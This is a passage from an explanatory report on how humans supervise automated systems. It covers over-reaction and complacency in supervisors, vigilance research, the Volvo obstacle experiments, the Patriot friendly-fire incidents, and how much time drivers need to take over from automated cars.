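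Someone had to take over, since nobody was now flying the aircraft, but only a small intervention was needed: holding a steady pitch and thrust until the readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. He also overcorrected the roll from side to side for about half a minute, because the controls responded more sharply in roll than he was used to. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled near 38,000 feet. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and everyone on board died.

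The BEA attributed the excessive first inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by the unusual control mode and a lack of practice. Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Twenty-six years before the crash, Bainbridge had described this combination of rusty handling skills and an abnormal situation.

Startle explains the pilot's first few seconds of reaction better than his actions over the next four minutes. The BEA found his continued pulling harder to account for, and considered several contributing causes, including a display that at times guided him to pitch up and a possible belief that the aircraft was flying too fast. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot ever referred to a stall. The crew therefore made both kinds of error on one flight, first intervening too hard and then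 missing the stall this had caused. A design that only made the first response gentler would have left the second problem in place.

### What over-reaction costs

On a road, the vehicle behind often bears the risk of hard braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour), one second apart. The front driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The rear car hits the front one about 3.3 seconds after the front driver started braking, travelling 12 metres per second faster than the front car. If the front driver had braked at 4 metres per second squared, the driver behind could have avoided a collision by braking at about 4.6.

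The gentler stop takes 112 metres, twice the distance of the harder one, so the front driver can stop gently only by braking early. It is unclear how often needless braking causes crashes on real roads. Yang and colleagues measured the traffic ahead and the car's own motion, so their data don't show how close the next driver behind came to hitting it.

Needless interventions can also make driving rougher. In the Japanese simulator, people who took over generally moved the car sideways faster than the automation did, although still within the normal range for a safe overtake at that speed.

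A supervisor who keeps correcting a system may eventually switch it off. In the Porsche study, drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.60, and all 17 said that fewer interventions would make them more satisfied. Interventions in situations the system was never built for were not significantly correlated with satisfaction. Drivers may be less bothered by what a system cannot do than by how it does the job it was built for. But the sample was small, and the correlation could also mean that drivers who were already dissatisfied intervened more. Drivers who switch a system off lose whatever protection it offered, including in situations it handles better than they do.

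### Whether it fades with experience

New users who start out nervous and then relax should use the automation more as the weeks pass and switch it back on sooner after taking over. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed 30 people new to such cars on their commutes for six to eight weeks and found no sign of this early nervousness. The drivers used the automation more than 70 percent of the time on the interstate, and neither that share nor the time they took to re-engage it changed significantly. But the cars issued more warnings about inattention or loose hands on the wheel as the weeks went on, which suggests that the drivers became less careful.

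Their result doesn't rule out early nervousness altogether. The researchers had encouraged people to use the automation whenever it seemed safe, which may have overcome any reluctance. They also measured how long the system was on, which barely changes when a driver brakes needlessly and re-engages it at once. Other evidence suggests that unease fades. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Sanbonmatsu and others in which new users grew less uncomfortable about not watching the automation closely.

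Interventions over driving style may instead become more frequent with experience. In trials before the main Porsche study, Schwager and colleagues noticed that drivers new to the system were cautious and began correcting it to suit themselves only once they were used to it. For the main study, the researchers therefore recruited only experienced users, who intervened every 1.7 minutes. Experts in the Japanese simulator also intervened needlessly, although they were new to that particular system.

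How much supervisors over-react probably depends on the kind of experience they have had. Hergeth and colleagues found that practice with takeovers helps. Months of uneventful automation offer no such practice, so a veteran may respond more roughly than a newcomer who recently drove by hand. No study described here followed the same supervisors for months and measured how hard they braked or steered in a real emergency, so it is unsafe to assume that a jumpy trainee will grow out of it or that a calm veteran will stay calm when something fails.

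### Practice, displays and gentler controls

Training only on emergencies teaches people that every irregularity is an emergency. Trainees also need harmless scenes that look alarming, so that they learn to tell the two apart, and they should find out afterwards which scenes required intervention. The Japanese participants' trust rose after a session containing only scenes the car could handle, but such a session could just as easily teach people never to intervene. The case for mixing the two kinds of scene rests mostly on signal detection theory, since neither the Japanese experiment nor Hergeth et al.'s compared mixed training with training on one kind alone.

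Training to prevent excessive interventions has to include the handover itself, preferably without warning, and then the small correction that is usually enough. A pilot could practise holding pitch and thrust after the autopilot switches off at cruising altitude. A description of takeover requests is easy to provide and worth including, but reading about a startling event is unlikely to make it less startling. In the experiment by Hergeth and his co-authors, preparation also lowered trust in the automation, so a trainer should check that it has not produced more needless interventions along with better takeovers.

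Displays can address drivers' doubts about what the automation has detected. In the overtaking scene, the display would need to mark the distant oncoming car and show that the automation will wait for it. The institute's simulator already had a traffic display, and people still intervened in a fifth of the overtakes, so a display that leaves out the object the driver is worried about may do little good. Explanations during a handover have a more limited effect. The Dutch assessors wanted to know the reason for takeover requests, but simulator evidence suggests that showing it makes drivers feel safer without improving how they take over.

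Designers can also give supervisors a milder option than taking full control. In the Japanese simulator, turning the wheel or pressing either pedal switched the automation off, so a participant who only wanted the car to hang back had to take over the whole manoeuvre. The Porsche drivers could nudge the set speed with a lever or press the accelerator briefly, and let the system carry on. They used the lever for most of their corrections on straight roads. A Level 3 car could offer a button for "wait" or "leave more room", and a factory controller could slow a process before stopping it.

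Slowing first gives people behind the car time to react and gives the supervisor time to see whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the intervention has only delayed the car by a few seconds. Slowing first works only when there is enough distance or time, so a supervisor still needs a way to stop at once. Making corrections easier may also lead supervisors to make more of them. Many of the Porsche drivers' corrections took the car over the speed limit, so a designer may not want to make every correction easy, or to build a car that learns to make them by itself.

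## Why supervisors stop checking

A Porsche driver who corrects the car every couple of minutes is at least watching it, but other supervisors look away, or look straight at a problem and do nothing. People lose attention during a long watch, search less carefully for things they rarely find, and come to trust a machine that has always worked. Most supervisors also have something else to do. Any of these causes can lead to the same miss, so it is often impossible to tell them apart from an accident record. Designers still have to distinguish them, because a supervisor who demands too much evidence before acting needs different help from one who never sees the evidence.

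### Less able to see, or less willing to report

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about what changes in an observer during a watch. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent told a 1961 symposium that observers probably stay as good at recognising signals but become stricter about reporting them. According to *The vigilance decrement*, two papers published in 1963 reported conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers' threshold for reporting a signal rose. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a clock hand that occasionally paused, and found that their sensitivity fell. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, so reluctance to respond could not explain the result.

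John Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, later reviewed the evidence and listed more than ten studies that found no loss of sensitivity. Five others found a loss, but all used the same pausing clock and came from Mackworth or Taylor. Some researchers proposed a compromise in which the threshold rises when events come slowly, and sensitivity also falls when they come fast.

Part of the difficulty is that observers in these experiments make very few false alarms, and *Beyond detection rate* points out that a false-alarm rate near zero has almost no room to fall. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity of 3 raises the threshold from 3 to 3.5. The share of signals caught drops from 50 to 31 percent. Expected false alarms in 500 harmless events drop only from 0.7 to 0.1, so the experimenter may well count none in either period. If the experimenter follows a common convention and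 replaces zero with half a false alarm, the calculated sensitivity (d') is 3.1 before the change and 2.6 after. Sensitivity then appears to have fallen by half a unit, although only the threshold changed.

Whether a finding can be replicated can depend on the choice of formula. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated an experiment by Thomson and colleagues and reproduced the original result with corrected measures of signal detection but not with the traditional ones.

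Newer experiments avoid the problem by varying how obvious the target is. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people watched pairs of small marks appear 40 times a minute against flickering noise, and reported any pair that was too far apart. The researchers plotted how often people responded at each separation. A stricter threshold for responding shifts the curve sideways, and lost sensitivity makes it less steep. If people's minds sometimes wander completely, the curve levels off below 100 percent, because they sometimes miss even a huge gap.

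The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though the fast pace and the noise should have favoured one. Instead, thresholds rose and lapses became more frequent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity and concluded that it had used the wrong model. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a replication with a preregistered analysis, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decline to thresholds and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, identifies the same two mechanisms.

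On balance, the evidence therefore favours Broadbent's account, with lapses added. But this evidence comes from simple displays, and it doesn't rule out Teichner's suspicion that observers' eyes tire when they have to follow a moving signal.

Designers need to distinguish lapses of attention from a high threshold for reporting hazards and from poor eyesight. Someone who is daydreaming responds to nothing, which lowers both correct reports and false alarms and is easily mistaken for caution. Paying people more for each hazard they report may lower their threshold, but it can't help during a lapse.

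### The effect of rarity

A break restores a tired observer, but it doesn't make failures less rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, typically in less time than it takes to find one.

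Most of this looks like a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. In later experiments by Wolfe's laboratory, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but they also made fewer false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun had found the same pattern decades earlier in their disks experiment. They varied the share of rows containing a larger disk from 2 to 36 percent, and both correct reports and false alarms rose as targets became more common.

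A higher threshold is also optimal under signal detection theory when targets are rare. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 3 misses 7 percent of targets when half the images contain one, the same rate as Wolfe's volunteers. The ideal observer misses 22 percent when one image in ten contains a target, and 51 percent when one in a hundred does. By that standard, the volunteers missed too few of the rare targets because, like most observers, they had not raised their threshold far enough.

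At an airport or on a motorway, though, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the ideal threshold for reporting a target may be no higher when targets are rare. The extra misses are then a real fault. Ending a search early is harder to defend as a sensible threshold, because the searcher has not collected all the evidence. A supervisor whose displays almost never show anything wrong may also cut each look short, and real failures usually appear in far fewer than one look in a hundred.

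### Trust in a steady machine

Rarity can't explain a well-known result by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers flew a simple simulator, keeping a target centred and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, the volunteer had to notice and press a key. For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of faults throughout, either 87.5 or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

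Volunteers caught about 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it varied, although the failure rate, averaged over the two groups in each condition, was the same. People seem to have got into the habit of not checking the system with constant reliability, even though its most reliable version missed one fault in eight.

Trust of this kind impairs detection mainly by making people look at the gauges less often. The volunteers could easily recognise an out-of-range gauge if they looked at it. Their sensitivity (d') calculated over the whole session would still fall, even though their eyesight and knowledge were unchanged. Retraining them to recognise faults would therefore achieve little.

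Trust can also raise the threshold for intervening in a supervisor who is still checking. In the earlier example, a supervisor for whom a miss was 100 times as bad as a needless intervention caught about eight dangers in ten with the best threshold, 2.27. If the same supervisor believes that dangers are ten times rarer than they are, the best threshold seems to be 3.04, and the supervisor catches only about five in ten. Needless interventions fall from about 117 to 12, so the supervisor will look calmer and more competent until something goes wrong.

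### Other work to do

Parasuraman and his co-authors ran a second experiment in which the automation watched the gauges as before but the volunteers had no other task. Removing their other work enabled the volunteers to catch nearly all of the automation's failures, at least in sessions of that length.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency mainly as a way of allocating attention. A person with several tasks has to divide attention between them, and it makes sense to take it from the task a machine is already doing. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person takes a little more next time. A failure would correct the habit, but a good machine seldom fails. On this account, complacency need not involve laziness or even a conscious decision.

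Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experienced pilots and air traffic controllers as well as in students, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Experts recognise a fault faster than novices, but they still have to look at the right display. They may check less often because they have seen the machine work properly for more years and often have more to do. The effect on detection resembles a loss of sensitivity, because looking at the wrong display provides no evidence of the fault.

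Taking away a supervisor's other tasks leaves them with a monotonous watch like Mackworth's clock test, in which people missed more signals as time went on. Some research on automated driving suggests that a second task can keep a driver from becoming drowsy, but that a demanding one delays the return to driving. Adjusting the workload alone probably can't prevent both problems over a whole shift.

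### Drivers over days and weeks

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, too short to show whether people check less after weeks with the same machine. The most careful evidence for cars comes from the 30 Utah commuters described earlier, whose use of automation held steady while their warnings increased. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports the project's other measurements.

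The researchers told the commuters to drive without automation on one randomly chosen day a week. The random assignment matters because drivers who choose for themselves tend to switch the automation off in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they are also less likely to pick up a phone. Automation seemed to increase texting, fidgeting and signs of fatigue when compared with those self-chosen stretches of manual driving, but there was no significant increase in any of them when compared with the days of compulsory manual driving.

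Phone use rose with every week of the study, whether the automation was on or off. The drivers may have been getting used to the car or to the camera. If the study had filmed only automated driving, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the automation.

The researchers also tested drivers before and after the weeks of commuting with a small buzzer taped to the arm. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button when they felt it. A slower response suggests that the road is taking up more of the driver's attention. On a straight, busy interstate, drivers at first responded 45 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on than off, as if they were supervising it closely. After six to eight weeks, the difference was 20 milliseconds. On a winding mountain road, it fell only from 48 to 45 milliseconds.

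This suggests that the drivers relaxed only where the road was easy, roughly as a sensible supervisor would. Drowsiness might also slow a driver's response to a buzzer, but recordings of brain activity showed no sign that automation or practice had made the drivers less engaged. But a researcher sat in the car during these tests. When commuting alone, some drivers got nearly two warnings a minute and treated them as a nuisance, touching the wheel to silence them. In surveys, the drivers said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander.

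The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a larger change in the month-long trial with MIT mentioned earlier, whose results Reagan and colleagues published in 2021. After a month of using a Volvo's lane-centring system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. In 2024 the institute reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, or about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, which drivers can do without learning to watch the road.

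People can stop looking much faster when the job allows it. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make the same half-hour commute on five consecutive days in a simulated Level 3 car. They could bring whatever they liked, and more than 80 percent used their phones. The share of the automated stretch they spent looking at the road fell from about a third on Monday to less than a fifth on Friday. Looking away was not complacency, since the car was supposed to alert them to take over, usually with 60 seconds' notice.

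On Thursday, the car gave them only ten seconds' notice, with an urgent alarm. Their trust did not fall that day or the next, and by Friday it was significantly higher than on Tuesday. Perhaps it shouldn't have fallen, because the car had warned them and they had coped. They had learned that the warning works, but not what would happen if it failed to sound. One frightening handover may therefore do little to make people watch more closely.

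Some drivers keep their hands off the wheel for too long on their first day with the automation. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, analysed video of 12 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot on English roads for about 40 minutes. The car displayed a warning after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel, and 11 of the 12 triggered it at least once. One went 77 seconds without touching the wheel, didn't notice the message on the display and didn't at first understand what the alarm meant. This driver seemed to be watching the road the whole time.

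Four of the 12 also lost track of whether Autopilot was on. One, curious to see whether the car would take an exit by itself, kept both hands near the wheel but had already switched the system off with a small movement, so for a moment nobody was steering. These drivers had an experienced safety driver beside them, which may have made them bolder, and a single drive doesn't show what they would do after a month. But their mistakes show that a supervisor has to check both the road and the machine, and can neglect either.

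### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

A driver can also keep watching and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers in all. In two of them, 76 people supervised what they believed was a highly reliable automated Volvo while it followed another car for half an hour. The car in front then changed lane and revealed an obstacle, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

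Drivers supervising automation can see an obstacle coming and still crash into it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of such drivers frame by frame in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the car in front, and reappeared with about three seconds left. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

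All the drivers knew that they had to intervene when necessary, and 60 of them had received detailed classroom training. The instructions gave objects in the lane as an example of what the car couldn't handle. Even so, nearly all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

Pipkorn and colleagues compared the drivers by how far they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Some of the 46 drivers with high trust crashed, but none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the high-trust drivers waited longer to steer. They started 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers.

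These drivers could tell that there was an obstacle, but they had to judge whether the car would deal with it. A car that is about to brake looks exactly like one that isn't until it should have braked. In signal detection terms, expecting the car to cope raised the drivers' threshold for deciding that it wouldn't, and the evidence that could have met that threshold arrived too late to help. This is probably also why holding the wheel made no difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to.

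Drivers hit the model car about as often as the bag (8 crashes in 30 against 13 in 46), so the crashes probably can't be explained by people choosing to drive over a bag. The timing of the trust ratings is a better reason for caution. Drivers gave them after the event, when those who had crashed had an obvious motive to say that they had relied on the car. Another is that a safety driver sat in the back seat, and the drivers may have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm.

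Expectation was not the whole story either. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half-hour. Inattention may have kept them from noticing how the car behaved, or both may have come from the same trust. Either way, a camera that checked only where they were looking at the end would have found nothing wrong. (Cameras of this kind, and the fatal crashes of cars that had them, come up later.)

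Other studies show milder delays. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising the automation responded to hazards later, and with less time to spare, than people driving by hand.

### When deferring to the machine means firing

Deference can lead a driver to do nothing when a car fails to brake, but in other systems it can lead a crew to launch a missile. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery.

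According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly, got no reply, and fired. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

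The result was an over-reaction, since nothing needed shooting down, but the supervisors' error was failing to stop the machine's mistake. Training supervisors only to act faster can therefore make things worse when the machine wrongly proposes acting.

The battery's crew had good reason for a low threshold for firing, because a real anti-radiation missile would have killed them and they had little evidence of their own to set against the computer's, so it would be unfair to call them complacent. The Ministry of Defence found that the Tornado's identification system had a fault that its aircrew could not have known about. A second set of identification codes, which all coalition aircraft used, had not reached the battery's computer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see who was flying where in the wider area. The computer's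 criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though the board of inquiry thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures. If so, the procedures had already set how far the crew should trust the machine.

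Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The AI Incident Database records that the system misclassified his aircraft and someone then approved the launch.

In both accounts a person had to approve the launch, but Patriot can also fire without approval. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how crews in both Gulf wars let the system engage ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while they monitored it. It succeeded against those missiles, but misclassified tracks also led to what the report calls an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces. In automatic mode, a supervisor who does nothing has in effect agreed to fire. All the causes of inattention described above then lead to needless launches, and a delay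 that might have saved the Tornado would not help unless it also held back the launch.

### When it makes sense not to check

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more. The psychologist Neville Moray objected in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003) that researchers often call people complacent without working out how much checking would have been right. Even a perfect monitor with several displays to watch will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when something fails, so missing a failure is not enough to show complacency.

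How much checking is right depends on what a look costs and what it can prevent. Suppose that failures occur λ times an hour, that each leaves a period of w hours in which someone can still prevent a harm H, and that one look costs c. A supervisor who looks every T hours, where T is longer than w, catches a share w/T of the failures. The expected cost per hour is then

c/T + λH(1 − w/T) = λH + (c − λHw)/T

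If c is less than λHw, looking more often keeps reducing the loss, so the supervisor should look at least once in every period w. If c is greater, the supervisor should not look at all. On these assumptions, glancing occasionally is never the best policy, although most people do it.

In a chemical plant where a fault takes half an hour to become dangerous, an operator who checks every half-hour catches every fault. A driver who has only three seconds to react would catch one failure in ten by glancing every 30 seconds, and so has to watch all the time. If an hour of the driver's attention is worth 20 dollars and the car fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, watching costs 20,000 dollars for each failure caught, which is well worth paying to avoid a serious crash. If the car fails only once in 100,000 hours, the cost rises to 2 million dollars, more than most crashes cost but less than a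 fatal one. Both figures double if the driver catches only half of the failures.

A person who stops watching a very reliable machine may be making a reasonable choice for themselves, but perhaps not for others. A driver supervising an automated car bears all the boredom of watching, while other people on the road share the harm of a crash. A driver who considers only their own boredom and risk will therefore check less than everyone else's safety requires. The employer or manufacturer has to take the harm to others into account, since it decides what the supervisor's job requires.

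An evaluator can tell reasonable trust from excessive trust by seeing whether people change how much they check when they should. The Utah drivers showed signs of reasonable trust. They used the automation less in bad traffic or weather, and kept their attention on the winding road even after weeks of practice. The volunteers with steady automation in the 1993 experiment did much worse, missing two-thirds of the failures that happened in front of them.

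The evaluator can also ask supervisors what they expect the machine to do in particular situations and compare their answers with what it does. This would distinguish a Volvo driver who looked away despite knowing that the car would not stop for a stationary object from those who thought it would stop. Asking before anything goes wrong avoids relying on people's explanations after a crash, though the Volvo results suggest that someone can pass a classroom test and still expect the car to brake.

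Personal experience justifies much less trust than it seems to. By a standard rule of thumb, a driver who has used the automation for n hours without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than 3/n times an hour. Someone who uses it for 40 minutes each working day reaches 20 hours in six weeks. If nothing has gone wrong by then, that driver can be confident only that it fails less than about once in seven hours. Showing by experience alone that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours would take the same driver about 18 years of commuting. Evidence for a failure rate that low has to come from the records of many cars, including failures that other drivers caught in time.

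## Deciding how much time a person needs to take over

A Level 3 driver may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes, so the designer has to decide how early to issue it. Researchers have measured takeover time in well over a hundred experiments, but the average of their results plus a small margin is a poor basis for this decision. In most of the experiments, they stopped timing before the driver was fully in control, and slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash, need more time than the average.

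### From the first glance to steady control

The driver has to notice the request to take over, look at the road, understand what is wrong, choose what to do, do it, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, and drivers don't always take them in that order.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed several of the steps on a Swedish test track. They reused the scene from the Volvo experiments described earlier, where the car in front changes lane to reveal a stationary model car. This time, a hidden driver in the back controlled the car, so it seemed to the 33 drivers to need no supervision. They could use a phone, a magazine or a tablet. The takeover request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, always before the obstacle was revealed.

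On average, drivers looked at the dashboard message after 0.8 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds. They first looked at the road after about 3 seconds, and switched the automation off, by holding down two buttons, after 4.4 to 5 seconds. They did not watch the road steadily until 5.7 seconds after the late request and 9.3 seconds after the early one. A sensor in the steering wheel would therefore have detected drivers' hands at least three seconds before they were watching the road steadily.

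Timing how long a driver takes to understand the road situation is harder than timing how long they take to look at the road. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) assessed understanding by checking whether drivers did what the road required after a takeover request. According to the summary, 97 people took part in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, and the researchers analysed data from 87 of them. The car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes while the driver played Tetris on a phone, watched a film, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. It then issued a takeover request because there were roadworks ahead or a traffic jam was clearing. The researchers told drivers to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

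At UCL, only 12 percent of those playing Tetris and 16 percent of those watching a film stopped the activity completely before driving. Many drove off with the game's music or the film still running. At least nine in ten magazine readers put the magazine away. After the request to take over, drivers spent more than 20 seconds looking at the road but only about a quarter of a second looking in the rear-view mirror. About 17 percent of drivers at UCL and 10 percent at Loughborough never reached the speed required by the roadworks or surrounding traffic, although all of them had taken over by the definition most experiments use.

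The two sites handed over control differently. At UCL, drivers took control by touching the wheel or a pedal, while at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. At Loughborough, 83 percent of the Tetris players put the phone away first. The spoken step may not be why so many did, since the group had only 24 people and the simulators also differed. But a handover that takes effect at the first touch of the wheel makes it easy to start driving with a phone in the other hand.

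Even a driver who understands the situation needs a little longer to get used to controlling the car. In their road-work paper, Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study on public roads in which drivers' control settled within five seconds of taking over. They also point out that a slow takeover doesn't necessarily lead to poor driving. Someone who spends six seconds looking around before touching the controls may then steer well, if there is still time.

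Published takeover times leave out most of this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers stop timing when the driver presses a button or touches the wheel. Others stop at the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way, so even this stricter definition excludes what the driver does after starting to act.

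### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of these measurements, combining 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used real cars. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

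To see what makes people slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, so that everything else stayed the same:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
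| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

The last four rows are each based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found the opposite effect for traffic, with shorter takeover times when traffic was heavier. Both results could be right in different experiments, since busy traffic gives the driver more to check but also more reason to hurry.

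The first row of the table is the most awkward for a designer because drivers who have more time take more time. Their takeover time is therefore partly a choice and doesn't show how fast they could have been. But they use only part of the extra time. A review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that takeover time increases by 0.27 seconds for each additional second of time budget. Raising the budget from 7 to 10 seconds would then lengthen the takeover by about 0.8 seconds and leave the driver about 2.2 seconds more to deal with the problem.

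Professional drivers who are watching the road take over much faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers of automated cars. They note that results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially. The drivers' job also matters. Manufacturers employ test drivers to watch the road, so a designer can infer very little from their reaction times about how quickly someone playing Tetris would take over.

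### The slow drivers

A time budget equal to the mean takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. Most takeover times are fairly short, but a few people take several times as long as most. In their slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individuals may have taken much longer than the means, and that the drivers who crash are outliers.

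We can estimate how long this tail is from the British data. UCL drivers who had been holding a phone took 4.58 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.18. A common model for reaction times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. For a mean m and standard deviation s, the bell curve's variance is ln(1 + s²/m²), which is 0.39 here, and its centre is ln(m) minus half the variance, or 1.33. The model predicts a median of 3.8 seconds and the real median was 3.74, so it fits well at least in the middle of the distribution.

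According to this model, 38 percent of drivers playing on a phone take longer than the mean to take over. After 7 seconds, the time budget that researchers most often test, 16 percent have still not taken over, and after 10 seconds 6 percent have not. Covering 99 percent of them requires 16 seconds, and covering 99.9 percent requires about 26. The last figure is an extrapolation from 63 people and could easily be wrong by several seconds, but it is not absurd, because the slowest takeover in the study, by a driver who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds.

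People would probably take over faster in a visible emergency. The British drivers had up to 30 seconds and no sign of danger, and Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. But a takeover request often comes before any danger is visible.

Anything that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. In the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82. At UCL, holding a phone instead of drinking water added 1.5 seconds to the mean. In the lognormal model, it raises the time that covers 95 percent of drivers by nearly 4 seconds, from 6.7 to 10.6. Reporting only means would greatly understate the delay for the slowest drivers.

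People are often slow to take over for mundane reasons. One of the Swedish drivers had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook when the request came. Two others pressed the buttons too briefly, or pressed next to them. In London, some people stopped to put the cap back on a pen. Designers can remove some of these delays, for instance with buttons that are hard to miss, but some drivers will always be out of position when the request comes.

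### Too late or too early

A driver who has taken over still needs time to act, so Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into takeover time and a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre. They calculated the buffer by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten studies. On average, takeover took 2.65 seconds and the buffer was 6 seconds.

Those averages describe what researchers have recommended, which may not be quite what drivers need, and the takeover part is again a mean. One study in the review tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit. Adding 4 seconds to the 10.6 seconds that covers 95 percent of the London phone players gives a time budget of nearly 15 seconds, compared with under 9 from the averages.

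If the buffer is too short, even a driver who isn't startled has to steer sharply, because the car must move the same distance sideways in less time. Suppose a car must move 3.5 metres sideways, about one lane. If it accelerates sideways for half the available time t and decelerates for the other half, the acceleration needed is 4 × 3.5/t². With 3 seconds left, that is 1.6 metres per second squared, which passengers hardly notice. With 2 seconds it is 3.5, and with 1.5 seconds it is 6.2, close to what tyres can manage on a wet road. Taking one more second to find the wheel can therefore turn a lane change into a swerve.

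In the Swedish experiment, the extra time made drivers steer more gently. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 2.5 metres per second squared after the late request and 1.5 after the early one, which gave 18 seconds' notice. A third group, who had been steering for themselves with adaptive cruise control on, averaged 2.1, so people who had not been driving avoided the obstacle more smoothly than this group when they got the early request.

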